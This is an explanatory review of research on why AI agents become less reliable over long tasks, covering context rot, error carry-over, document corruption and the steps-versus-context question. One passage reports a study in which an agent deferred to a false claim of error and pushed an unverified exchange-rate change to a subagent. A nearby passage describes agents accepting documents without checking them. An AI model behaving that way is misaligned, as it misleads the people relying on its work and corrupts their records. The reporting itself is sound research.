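The researchers also shuffled the sentences in the same haystacks, which kept the topic, length and needle the same but made the text incoherent. All 18 models did better, on average, with the shuffled text. This is surprising because an out-of-place sentence should be easier to notice in a coherent essay than in a jumble. Dilution doesn't obviously explain the result, since the number of tokens is the same. The researchers suggest that the structure of a text affects how the model distributes its attention, but they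 did not test this and say they cannot explain context rot in general. The result is slightly discouraging for agents, because their files and records are mostly orderly.

Reasoning before answering helps but has not removed the problem. In the test with chat histories, which also contained distractors, the models that could reason first improved noticeably but still did worse on the full history than on the extract.

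An agent also adds distractors to its own context. A search tool ranks text by how well it matches the query, so its wrong results are more likely to be near misses than random text. Du and colleagues mention earlier studies of document search systems in which accuracy often stopped improving, or fell, as the system gave the model more documents. Tool descriptions can distract the model in a similar way. If an agent has one tool for looking up purchase orders and another for sales orders, both descriptions are in the context at every step, and one is a distractor whenever the agent needs the other.

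Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, lists several ways a context can go wrong. "Context confusion" occurs when superfluous facts influence the answer, and "context clash" when tools or other information conflict. Breunig keeps memory switched off in chat assistants because it mixes notes from work with notes from a project with his son. These are a practitioner's examples, without measurements. They are consistent with the experiments on single questions, but they don't show how much accuracy an agent loses with 50 tools instead of five.

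### How the models of 2026 score

The newest models do far better on some of these tests. One is MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several similar requests and the model must return a particular one, such as the third. The other requests are distractors, so the test combines length with distraction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the version with eight similar requests. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3%.

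The finished invoice task, at 400,000 tokens, would fall in the range where Astra made no mistakes. Doubling the length lowered Astra's score by 3.7 points, compared with 17.7 for Sol. The software developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges, which is fair if the challenge is finding the right item among near-identical ones. However, OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a company that chooses a cheaper setting might not match it.

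Scores also vary more among cheaper models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives results on Google's own version of MRCR, again with eight similar requests and with inputs averaging 128,000 tokens. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.0%, up from 91.8% for its predecessor, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 93.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 81.5%. Many companies will run their agents on models like these, and a model that picks the wrong item nearly one time in five at 128,000 tokens would need help processing 200 invoices.

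GraphWalks, another long-context test, is less flattering to most of the leading models. The input is a large network of points, each labelled with a random-looking code, and a list of the links between them. Starting from one point, the model must follow the links outwards and list the points it reaches. The score, called F1, combines how many of the listed points are right with how many of the right points are on the list. Google DeepMind reports these results for inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens:

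| Model | GraphWalks score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% |

Astra's GraphWalks score is far below its 96.3% on the longest MRCR inputs, so a model can be excellent at finding information in a long context and much weaker at working with it. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models, which could still recite material from long inputs but could no longer reason well about it. However, Hong and colleagues note that longer GraphWalks inputs contain larger networks, which make the task harder, so a low score does not measure context rot alone.

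Results for Claude Mythos 5 suggest that accuracy on long inputs depends a great deal on the task. According to Agentpedia, which summarizes Anthropic's own figures, the model scored 91.1 on a GraphWalks task that involves following links with 256,000 tokens of input, and 79.4 with a million. On an easier GraphWalks task, finding only the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 with a million tokens. If length were the main obstacle, that score should have been lower.

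The scores also depend on who runs the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Yet Google's score for Fable 5.1 is 14 points below Anthropic's score for the older Mythos 5, even though Google also used shorter inputs. Different settings, such as how long the model may reason, could explain this. Small gaps between companies' models in such tables mean little. Fable 5.2 came out in November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a successor to GPT-6 Astra, so the scores for both families are one release out of date.

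Of the effects measured in 2025, only the harm from near-identical distractors has clearly shrunk, and MRCR tests a narrow form of it. Each MRCR question specifies exactly which kind of request to look for, and the only difficulty is counting to the right one. An invoice agent has to tell this year's order from last year's by dates and amounts, and it may have to work out for itself that those are the details that matter.

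MRCR and GraphWalks don't retest the other effects. Neither uses questions that share few words with the answer, compares orderly text with shuffled text, gives the same question with a full history and with a short extract, or varies the amount of blank filler around a fixed problem. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 were already much less sensitive to blank filler than the small open models, so newer models may be less sensitive still, but Astra's MRCR scores don't show whether they are. Outside researchers could repeat most of these tests on the new models, but not masking, which requires access to the model's internal calculations that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't give them.

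MRCR always contains the item the model has to find. When an agent checks accounts, however, the most important discrepancy may be that an invoice has no delivery record. AbsenceBench, a 2025 test, measures whether models recognize that a piece of text is missing, and accuracy on it also fell as inputs grew.

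## How an agent's mistakes carry forward

The p^n model also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In a real run, a mistake persists, and later steps may use it. Suppose that at invoice 40 the agent misreads €1,540 as €15,400, adds it to the running total and writes it in the spreadsheet. The wrong figure is now in both the context and the work product.

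A mistake in the context affects only the current run, and the harness can remove it by clearing the history. But a mistake in the spreadsheet stays in the file, so if the company starts a fresh agent the next morning, that agent will find €15,400 there, with nothing to show that the figure is wrong.

### Mistakes in the context

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that isolates the first route. The model receives a dictionary that gives each five-letter English word a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running sum and report the result. If the sum is 30 and the next word is "apple", whose number is 12, the right answer is 42. The prompt supplies both the plan and the facts, so any wrong answer is a failure to carry out a known procedure.

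The first tests used small and medium-sized models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a wrong sum. If a model were 99% accurate on every turn, its chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

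Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous sum, right or wrong, so an early error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Either the growing context was lowering accuracy, or the model's earlier mistakes were causing new ones. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They kept the history the same length each time and changed only the share of errors in it.

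Both causes reduced accuracy. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, largely avoided the effect of length, at least over 100 short turns. They were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors.

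This probably happens because language models are trained to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at this, which may be why greater size doesn't help prevent these errors.

Correct steps may also make later steps more likely to be correct. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models work out eight moves of a puzzle at a time. When GPT-5.2 got the first move right, it tended to get the rest right too. Some of this pattern may arise only because easy positions tend to follow one another.

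Self-conditioning had little effect on reasoning models. When Sinha and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that extra training that rewards correct answers may weaken these models' tendency to continue a pattern, and that the models treat each turn more independently because their earlier reasoning is absent from the history. Asking a model without that training to reason step by step did not stop self-conditioning. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but that is easy to do in this task because the last sum contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

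Reasoning also made a large difference in a separate test, which measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models could handle no more than six. With reasoning, the count was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are from 2025, and all four companies have since released much stronger models. The test also doesn't measure self-conditioning, because a single turn has no earlier answers in its history.

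Adding numbers from a dictionary is very different from office work, so to see whether real agents behave similarly, the researchers read annotated failures from three agent tests and looked for runs in which one mistake seemed to lead to the next. In one such run, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers estimated that these runs made up about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world.

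Those percentages don't establish that the first mistake caused the later ones, because a hard task can cause both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this objection to most of the evidence that agents fail more after an error, and treats the experiment with artificial histories as the closest to a proper intervention. None of the later studies described below repeats that experiment on a leading 2026 model. Most current agents run on reasoning models, so self-conditioning in its original form may now be a minor problem for them, but the direct evidence for this comes from one model family on one task.

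### Wrong values and repeated actions

A mistake can also carry forward through the context even if the model makes no new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on a ledger task that required numbering each record as it arrived. Without interference, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. In 20 new runs, Serval raised the number in the model's latest answer by 10 at around step 100. In every run, the model continued from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high about 20 steps later.

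The model added one correctly every time, so the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used would count each of those later steps as a success, although every number was wrong. A company that wants to know what it owes would not care whether a wrong number came from a new mistake or an earlier one, but the difference affects the remedy. A model that is better at arithmetic would make fewer new mistakes, but it would still carry an earlier one through to the end.

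*Debugging code world models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that predict what a program does as it runs. The models had to track a set of values through up to 128 changes, and their accuracy fell sharply as the number of changes grew. This happened mainly because the model at some point wrote a wrong command, such as an incorrect swap, which made every later state wrong. When the researchers supplied the correct commands, the model tracked the values reliably for hundreds of steps.

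Long chains of dependent steps can therefore stay accurate if no false information enters them. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The paper presents the result as evidence against the pessimistic conclusions others have drawn from the running-sum experiment.

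Inherited mistakes seem to be common in less tidy work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses and sorts their wrong answers by cause. Errors specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of those of Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6. The most common of these were "cascade errors", in which a wrong intermediate result spreads to later turns. Failures to recall earlier information were less frequent.

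Keeping a failed action in an agent's context can make the agent more likely to repeat it. When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and the error message to the history, which is meant to help the model avoid the same mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this works on six small models. Among four possible next actions, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it.

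To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the call had been received. Most of the effect remained. The call's exact text accounted for 83% of it, so the main problem was copying, and a clearer error message would not have fixed it. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt and trying again was the worst option, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because a model with its randomness turned off makes the same choice when given the same context.

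That last result complicates the idea that clearing the history cures self-conditioning, because clearing removes the information that the action failed along with the bad example. Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect weakened as they got larger, so the numbers probably don't apply to commercial agents. The behaviour also occurs in larger models, though. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, mentions logs in which coding agents repeated failed calls and reread files they had already processed more often as their sessions grew longer.

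### Mistakes in the work product

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured the second route in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. For each of its 310 work environments, they collected a real document and wrote five to ten editing tasks that a user might request.

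Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would be very expensive, so the researchers made every edit reversible. One document is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. The model first splits the ledger into separate files by type of expense. It then receives those files with an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. If it does both edits perfectly, the result matches the original, so any difference in content is damage. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and compared the document with the original after each round trip.

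Every edit ran in a fresh session, in which the model received only the current files and one instruction. Only those files carried over from one edit to the next, so neither self-conditioning on a chat history nor a context that fills up over time can explain the results.

The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field, so that the score reflects content and ignores presentation. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg costs nothing, while changing it to 800 g costs a lot. The three best of the 19 models scored as follows:

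| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

A large failure here is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. For every model, such failures account for at least 80% of the total loss. Gemini's average of 80.9% therefore poorly describes a typical document, because most documents stayed in fairly good condition and a minority were badly damaged. No large failure occurred in 62% of its runs, and its smaller errors together lowered the score by less than three points on average.

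This makes the damage hard to catch by sampling. A bookkeeper who checks the first few edits will usually find nothing wrong and may reasonably stop checking. Weaker models mostly deleted content, and a deleted row can be detected by counting rows. The best models mostly altered content instead, which is harder to detect because an altered amount looks like any other amount.

Results also depended heavily on the field. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98%, the level at which the researchers consider a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields, and no other model did better. Tasks that rearranged a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, did more harm than local edits. Much of bookkeeping consists of such tasks.

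### Whether damage breeds more damage

In Laban and colleagues' results, damage seems to accumulate without speeding up, although they describe the errors as compounding. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after the first round trip and 71.5% after ten. If it had kept 94.3% on every trip, 56% would have remained after ten. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score kept falling, but more and more slowly, and ended at 58.7%.

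This slowdown could have several causes. The longer runs repeated the same edits, and the content most likely to break may have broken early. The slowdown could also come from mixing easy and hard cases, as in METR's data, if fragile documents lose most of their content quickly and the rest survive. None of this suggests that models are more careful with a damaged document, but the test gives no sign that each error makes the next more likely, which did happen in the running-sum experiment.

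After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. The score measures the share of content that survives, so the average line was evidently less likely to survive in a long document than in a short one.

Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered scores by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. The researchers call this snowballing, but the loss grew only about fivefold while the number of edits grew tenfold. Short tests can still mislead, because anyone who had tested only two edits would have thought size hardly mattered.

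Distractors also do more harm as edits accumulate. By default, the model received related files that it didn't need, such as Hack Club's list of accounts and its expense reimbursement policy. Removing them improved GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and 6.3 points after 20. For the other three models in this comparison, the gain after 20 edits ranged from 2.8 to 8.4 points.

### How far the document results apply

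In the main experiment, the model had to write out every file in full, so it could alter lines that the edit should not have touched. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models tools that change only part of a file or run a program on it. All four did slightly worse with these tools, by 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT 5.4, although the tools ought to prevent some unwanted changes. The models read more text when they used tools, and they often still wrote the files out themselves.

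After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the test as a stress test with a simplified harness and little human checking between steps. Microsoft says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and with tools made for a particular kind of document, and that the scores do not measure whether users got what they wanted.

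These are fair points, since few people would have a ledger split and merged ten times without looking at it. But the note gives no figures for how much the extra checks help, and Microsoft sells systems of this kind, so its assurance is weaker evidence than a second experiment. The round-trip method also misses some mistakes. If the model puts a train ticket in the file for office supplies, merging the files by date may return it to the right place, leaving the score unchanged.

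The models in the test are also old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4, and the company has released several stronger ones since. No one appears to have published a retest on those models. They would probably score higher, but it is unknown by how much.

Other work suggests that the problem also occurs outside round trips. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents on office documents, found that agents lost track of a document's overall state over many edits. They also completed local changes that broke formulas, validation rules or headings elsewhere in the file.

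### Why mistakes go unnoticed

An agent that found its mistakes quickly would limit the harm by either route, but agents don't seem to do this often. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs from a collection called TRAVERSE, in which agents often failed to recover after their first mistake and seldom noticed what they had done wrong.

The same paper uses a simple model to show why detecting mistakes matters so much. A run is either clean, contaminated by an uncorrected mistake, or beyond repair. Suppose that each step taken with an uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance of causing permanent harm, for instance because the agent sends a payment. If the agent also has a 45% chance per step of finding and fixing the mistake, one mistake in ten ends in permanent harm. If that chance is only 5%, half of them do, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes.

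Finding a mistake requires information that conflicts with it, and a fresh session may have none. Pushkin and Abbé call an extreme version of this the "no-recovery bottleneck". They studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. In one version, each call to the model received the rules, the winning strategy and the current position, and returned a single move. This kept the context very small, but after a wrong move, the next call started from the wrong position and had no information showing that it was wrong. A fresh agent that opens a damaged ledger has the same problem.

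Repeating the work can catch such errors, but only if the errors vary between attempts. In the puzzle, OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no mistakes on most positions but failed more than half the time on a few hard ones. On the hard ones, it tended to repeat the same wrong move, so a vote among many attempts produced the same error.

The model did better when it worked out several moves ahead, from both the current position and the previous one, and compared the results. A bad move often led to a contradiction, which the model could then correct. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces in each row, whereas choosing each move in isolation had stopped working beyond 11. Similarly, *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that in planning tasks, agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that looked ahead consistently did.

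However, a wrong move in a puzzle soon causes trouble because the rules are strict. When a ledger contains a wrong amount, the total still adds up, and nobody notices the error until they compare the entry with the invoice.

Asking models to check their own work has had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to re-examine their previous sum before each new one and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows and their accuracy collapsed sooner than without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating. In *DocOps*, agents failed most often by accepting a document that looked right without checking that it worked.

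### When outside feedback allows repair

Agents recover much better when a reliable source outside the model supplies the missing information. In Serval's counting task, the model never corrected the number that was 10 too high. Serval then repeated the experiment with the last correct count stated in a line before each new record, and all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The reminder was exact and appeared at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single correction would be enough.

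In programming, the usual outside source is an automatic test. A failing test gives the agent evidence that does not depend on its own reading of the code, and often points to the place that needs fixing. Some agents now organize their work around tests. *Delegent* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol takes 84 turns on a typical task in DeepSWE, a coding test, most of them in a long loop of editing, testing and fixing, while Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it edits and takes 18. These counts don't show how many mistakes either model repaired, but an agent that works in such a loop can recover from a wrong edit at turn 30 if a test exposes it at turn 31.

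The researchers connect the good Python results in DELEGATE-52 to training. Programs can check code automatically, which makes it easy to reward a model for getting code right. Tests during the task don't explain the results, because the models ran no code between edits in the main experiment.

Ordinary software can also check some parts of accounts automatically. Splitting and merging a ledger should not change the number of entries or their total, so the software can compare both before and after. This would catch a deleted row and usually an altered amount, but it would miss a payment recorded under the wrong supplier. To catch that, the software would need the original invoice.

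Wrong feedback can also do harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when someone claims that their correct work contains a mistake. In 35% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed that it had made the error and damaged the work while trying to fix it. Grok-4.5's typical failure was milder. In 6% of its runs, it said that the false claim was correct.

In one case, a finance employee pasted in a line that appeared to show that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had changed from 0.92 to 0.88, and asked the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, to have the file updated. According to the company's records, the approved rate was 0.92 and only the treasury's external feed could show a later change. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the pasted line anyway and passed the edit to a subagent. The subagent's instructions gave the new rate but not its source, so the subagent changed the file and then confirmed that it contained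 0.88.

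## Whether the number of steps or the length of the context does the damage

If the invoice agent does worse on 200 invoices than on 20, the remedy depends on whether the extra steps or the extra tokens are the cause. Clearing old invoices out of the context would help if the cause is the extra tokens. If it is the extra steps, the company needs a more accurate model, checks along the way, or fewer steps that depend on one another.

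Existing studies only partly separate the effects of step count and context length. Together, they indicate that both reduce reliability and that each can make the other worse. Agents with a long history take more steps to do the same job, and models with many items to process lose their place in a long input.

### Mittal's three conditions

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) compared conditions with equal numbers of steps, using nine models, 10,664 runs and four kinds of artificial task that software can check exactly. In the ledger task, the model keeps several account balances up to date and then reports one. In the refchain task, it follows a variable through a series of assignments, with distractors in between. In the cipher task, it applies a list of edits to a short string of characters. In the toolqa task, it must follow a hidden chain for a set number of hops. Each tool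 call reveals only the next hop, so the model can't plan the route in advance.

Mittal ran the first three tasks in three conditions, with 2 to 32 operations. In the natural condition, the model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history. In the compressed condition, it received the same instructions over the same number of turns but was given only recent history and a carried-over state. In the padded condition, all the operations arrived in a single prompt, with no filler added despite the condition's name.

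Success fell in every condition as the number of operations grew. Mittal found that each doubling of operations lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 in the natural condition, where the agent had its full history, and by 0.69 in the compressed condition, where the history was shortened. That cut the odds by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one. At those rates, consider an agent that succeeds 80% of the time with 2 operations. With 32 operations, it would succeed 41% of the time with the full history and 20% of the time with the shortened one.

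When everything was in one prompt, the slope was −0.40, statistically indistinguishable from the slope in the natural condition, but the models did worse from the start. That fits what Sinha and colleagues found when they asked models without reasoning to do several additions in a single turn.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. Mittal also warns companies that cutting an agent's history to save money is likely to make the agent less reliable.

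### What the shortened context left out

The warning is better supported than the conclusion about causes. Shortening a history removes information as well as tokens, and Mittal says the model in the compressed condition loses the scaffold of its own earlier reasoning. The models could have done worse because they lacked that reasoning, even if the extra tokens were also harmful. The carried-over state may also have caused problems, because the model cannot recalculate a wrong balance if the operation that produced it is no longer in the context.

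The design also lacks the most important comparison, which is the same number of operations with more text around them. The contexts were short. Thirty-two brief instructions and their replies probably come to a few thousand tokens, far below the lengths at which tests of context rot found large losses, so the experiment can't show that long contexts are harmless.

Shortening the context can also help when it keeps what the agent needs. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), an agent does parts of a task in separate branches and keeps only a summary of each branch. Its advantage over an ordinary agent grew as the researchers combined more questions, up to 50, into one task.

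Mittal's most striking result comes from toolqa, which ran only in the natural condition and so can't separate steps from context at all. These are the success rates for five of the nine models:

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
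| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Testing Qwen2.5-72B only on chains of two and four hops would not have revealed how it performed at 16. But the scores are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which implies about 15 runs for each. Two successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 4% to 38%.

All five models date from 2024, and current agents can go much further than 16 steps. In *ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 restored eight connected features of a web application in a run of 317 steps.

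### Why the projection for eight steps is 42%

Mittal also reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and says that applying the p^n formula to it gives the expected success rates on longer tasks. The projections are 42% at 8 steps, 36% at 15, 33% at 20, 30% at 30 and 24% at 100. They can't come from that calculation, because 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

Averaging in a different order could explain the gap. If Mittal raised the reliability of each combination of model and task to the eighth power before averaging, the most reliable combinations would account for nearly all of the result. For example, if 24% of the combinations never fail, 27% get 95% of their steps right, and 49% get 23% right, the mean reliability is 0.61 and the average success rate is within one percentage point of all five projections.

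Other mixtures might fit as well, so this doesn't establish how Mittal did the calculation. But if the explanation is right, the 42% doesn't describe any actual agent, because about half the combinations would fail almost immediately and about a quarter would still be succeeding after 100 steps. Mittal also names the projections after well-known tests, such as GAIA for 8 steps, but they extrapolate from Mittal's own puzzles and provide little evidence of how an agent would do on GAIA.

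### The same task after a longer history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, came closer to the comparison that Mittal's design lacks. They took 56 tasks that an agent had already completed on live websites and split each in two, so that the second half depended on the first. An agent might first look for hotels near a certain airport and then for restaurants "near that airport". Between the halves, the researchers inserted records of unrelated web tasks until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens, while keeping the second half the same.

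The four models succeeded 40% to 50% of the time with nothing inserted. At 150,000 tokens, the success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% for GPT-4.1 and from 46.2% to 21.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. The drop to less than 10% reported in the paper's summary therefore applies to GPT-4.1 but not to o4-mini.

Adding tokens clearly did harm here, at least tokens of this kind. The researchers lengthened the history by inserting other tasks, but they also moved the agent to the website where the last inserted task had ended. The agent then had to remember which site it needed and return there, which was unnecessary when nothing was inserted. Success fell sharply as soon as any tasks were inserted, so the interruption itself may have mattered as much as the length.

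The breakdown of failures supports this. Across all the histories, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right site in 72% of runs and Claude 3.7 in 48%. In most of the runs where an agent neither found the site nor finished the task, it carried on with the last inserted task. One agent was supposed to find a park map on the Six Flags website but kept looking for restaurants on Yelp.

When Claude 3.7 returned to the right site, it succeeded 48% of the time, about as often as the models did without the distracting history. GPT-4.1 succeeded in only 25% of such runs. The history therefore lowered Claude's success rate mostly by making it lose track of the task, while GPT-4.1 also did the task worse after returning to the right site. The comparison is rough because the agents probably returned more often on easier tasks.

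Agents took about as many steps as a person when no history was inserted, and many more as the inserted history grew. Most failed runs hit the step limit while the agent was repeating an action that didn't work or searching the wrong pages. Longer runs failed more often, so someone who looked only at run length might blame the extra steps, even though the longer history had caused them.

Chung and colleagues also had the models summarize the relevant parts of the history before each action. This brought modest gains at 150,000 tokens for three of the four models. In a few cases, the agent still went on with the wrong task even though the summary was relevant.

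### Long lists

Processing a long list requires both many operations and a long context. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, introduces a test of such work called Long-Transduction. The model reads a list of records, performs a simple operation on each, and writes out the results in order. The operation might be adding a few numbers, sorting some codes, looking up words in a dictionary or rearranging a table. The seven open models that completed the full test each received 1,440 such documents. These ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, split about evenly between the input and the required output.

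The score is the share of records that are exactly right, so a longer list doesn't lower it just by adding more chances to fail. It still fell by an average of 62.8% between the shortest and longest documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best model, fell from 90.9% to 55.4%, and Falcon-H1 34B fell from 71.9% to 3.6%.

This shows that accuracy on individual items gets worse, contrary to the p^n model. It doesn't show why, because the input, the output and the number of records all grew together. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. In the longest documents, DeepSeek got 96.1% of the additions right but only 26.2% of the table entries. Length and a large number of operations are therefore not enough to ruin accuracy if each operation is easy and everything it needs is in one line.

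Much of the rest seems to come from models losing their place in the list. In the sorting task, models often sorted codes correctly but took them from the wrong record. Removing the record numbers lowered accuracy by 64% in sorting and 66% in dictionary lookup. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, because one skipped record puts every later one out of position. An invoice agent can make the same mistake by checking invoice 113 correctly and writing the verdict in the row for invoice 112.

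This kind of error depends on both the number of steps and the length of the context. The model has to keep its place through a long series of outputs, and the input contains hundreds of similar records that act as distractors.

Willette and colleagues told the models not to think before answering and switched reasoning off where they could, so they didn't measure how a reasoning model would do. They left out commercial models, which in trial runs often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. Those responses would also be a problem for a company with a long list to process, but they are easier to notice than a shifted row.

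### More work in contexts of similar size

The best evidence from current models is Kim and colleagues' test of coding agents. The agent gets a copy of a web application with some features removed and must restore them. It can use the original application but can't read its code. The features depend on one another. For example, a user has to log in before creating a board and create the board before adding a card. Software then replays a user's clicks to check whether everything works.

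Nine models attempted 300 tasks that required restoring one to eight missing features. GPT-6 Astra completed every task with one missing feature, but only 64% of those with eight. Claude Opus 5 fell from 96% to 32%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 92% to 32%.

Longer contexts explain only part of this. The typical prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens between one feature and eight, but most of that growth had happened by four features, and success kept falling afterwards. The researchers also compared runs whose prompts were of similar size:

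| Average prompt size | 1 feature | 4 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 tokens | 82.6% | 51.8% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 tokens | 77.0% | 39.5% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 tokens | 54.5% | 33.3% | 23.1% |

Success falls steeply from left to right in every row, so extra missing features reduce success even when the context isn't longer. It also falls from top to bottom when there are one or four missing features, which longer contexts could explain. But prompt size wasn't controlled, and an agent that struggles with a task reads more files and makes more attempts, so failure may cause long contexts as well as result from them.

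Among runs of the same task, those with longer prompts were slightly more successful. This doesn't show that long contexts are harmless either, because the comparison pooled all nine models. Astra, the most successful model, also inspected the applications far more than the others did, and inspection tends to fill the context.

Independent errors don't fully explain the fall. If Opus 5 restored each feature 96% of the time regardless of the others, it would restore all eight in 72% of the eight-feature tasks, more than twice as often as it did. There were only 25 of these tasks, so the estimate is rough, but the difference is large.

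In this study, the larger task scope seems to have done harm partly because the agents took too few steps for the work they had to do. When the number of missing features rose from one to eight, the amount of code to restore grew more than ninefold, but the agents took only about twice as many steps. For each missing feature, they looked at the working application 8 times instead of 35, and they cut back checks of their own version by about as much. The study doesn't establish why they didn't do more.

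A robotics experiment in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows even more clearly that performance can drop without a long context. The model receives the positions of three cubes and the actions two robot arms can perform, then writes a complete plan for moving the cubes. The prompt is short even for the longest tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 96% to 26%, then 11%, then 4% as the researchers added subtasks over four levels. A full context can't explain these failures, though the task is harder than ordinary agent work because the model got no feedback while it planned.

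### Whether longer tasks fail in different ways

If more steps and longer context cause different kinds of failure, the mix of failures should change as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues report that it does, with planning errors and memory problems becoming dominant as tasks grow. Their test, HORIZON, lengthens tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and robotics by adding subtasks. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed, and had a language model sort the failures into seven categories.

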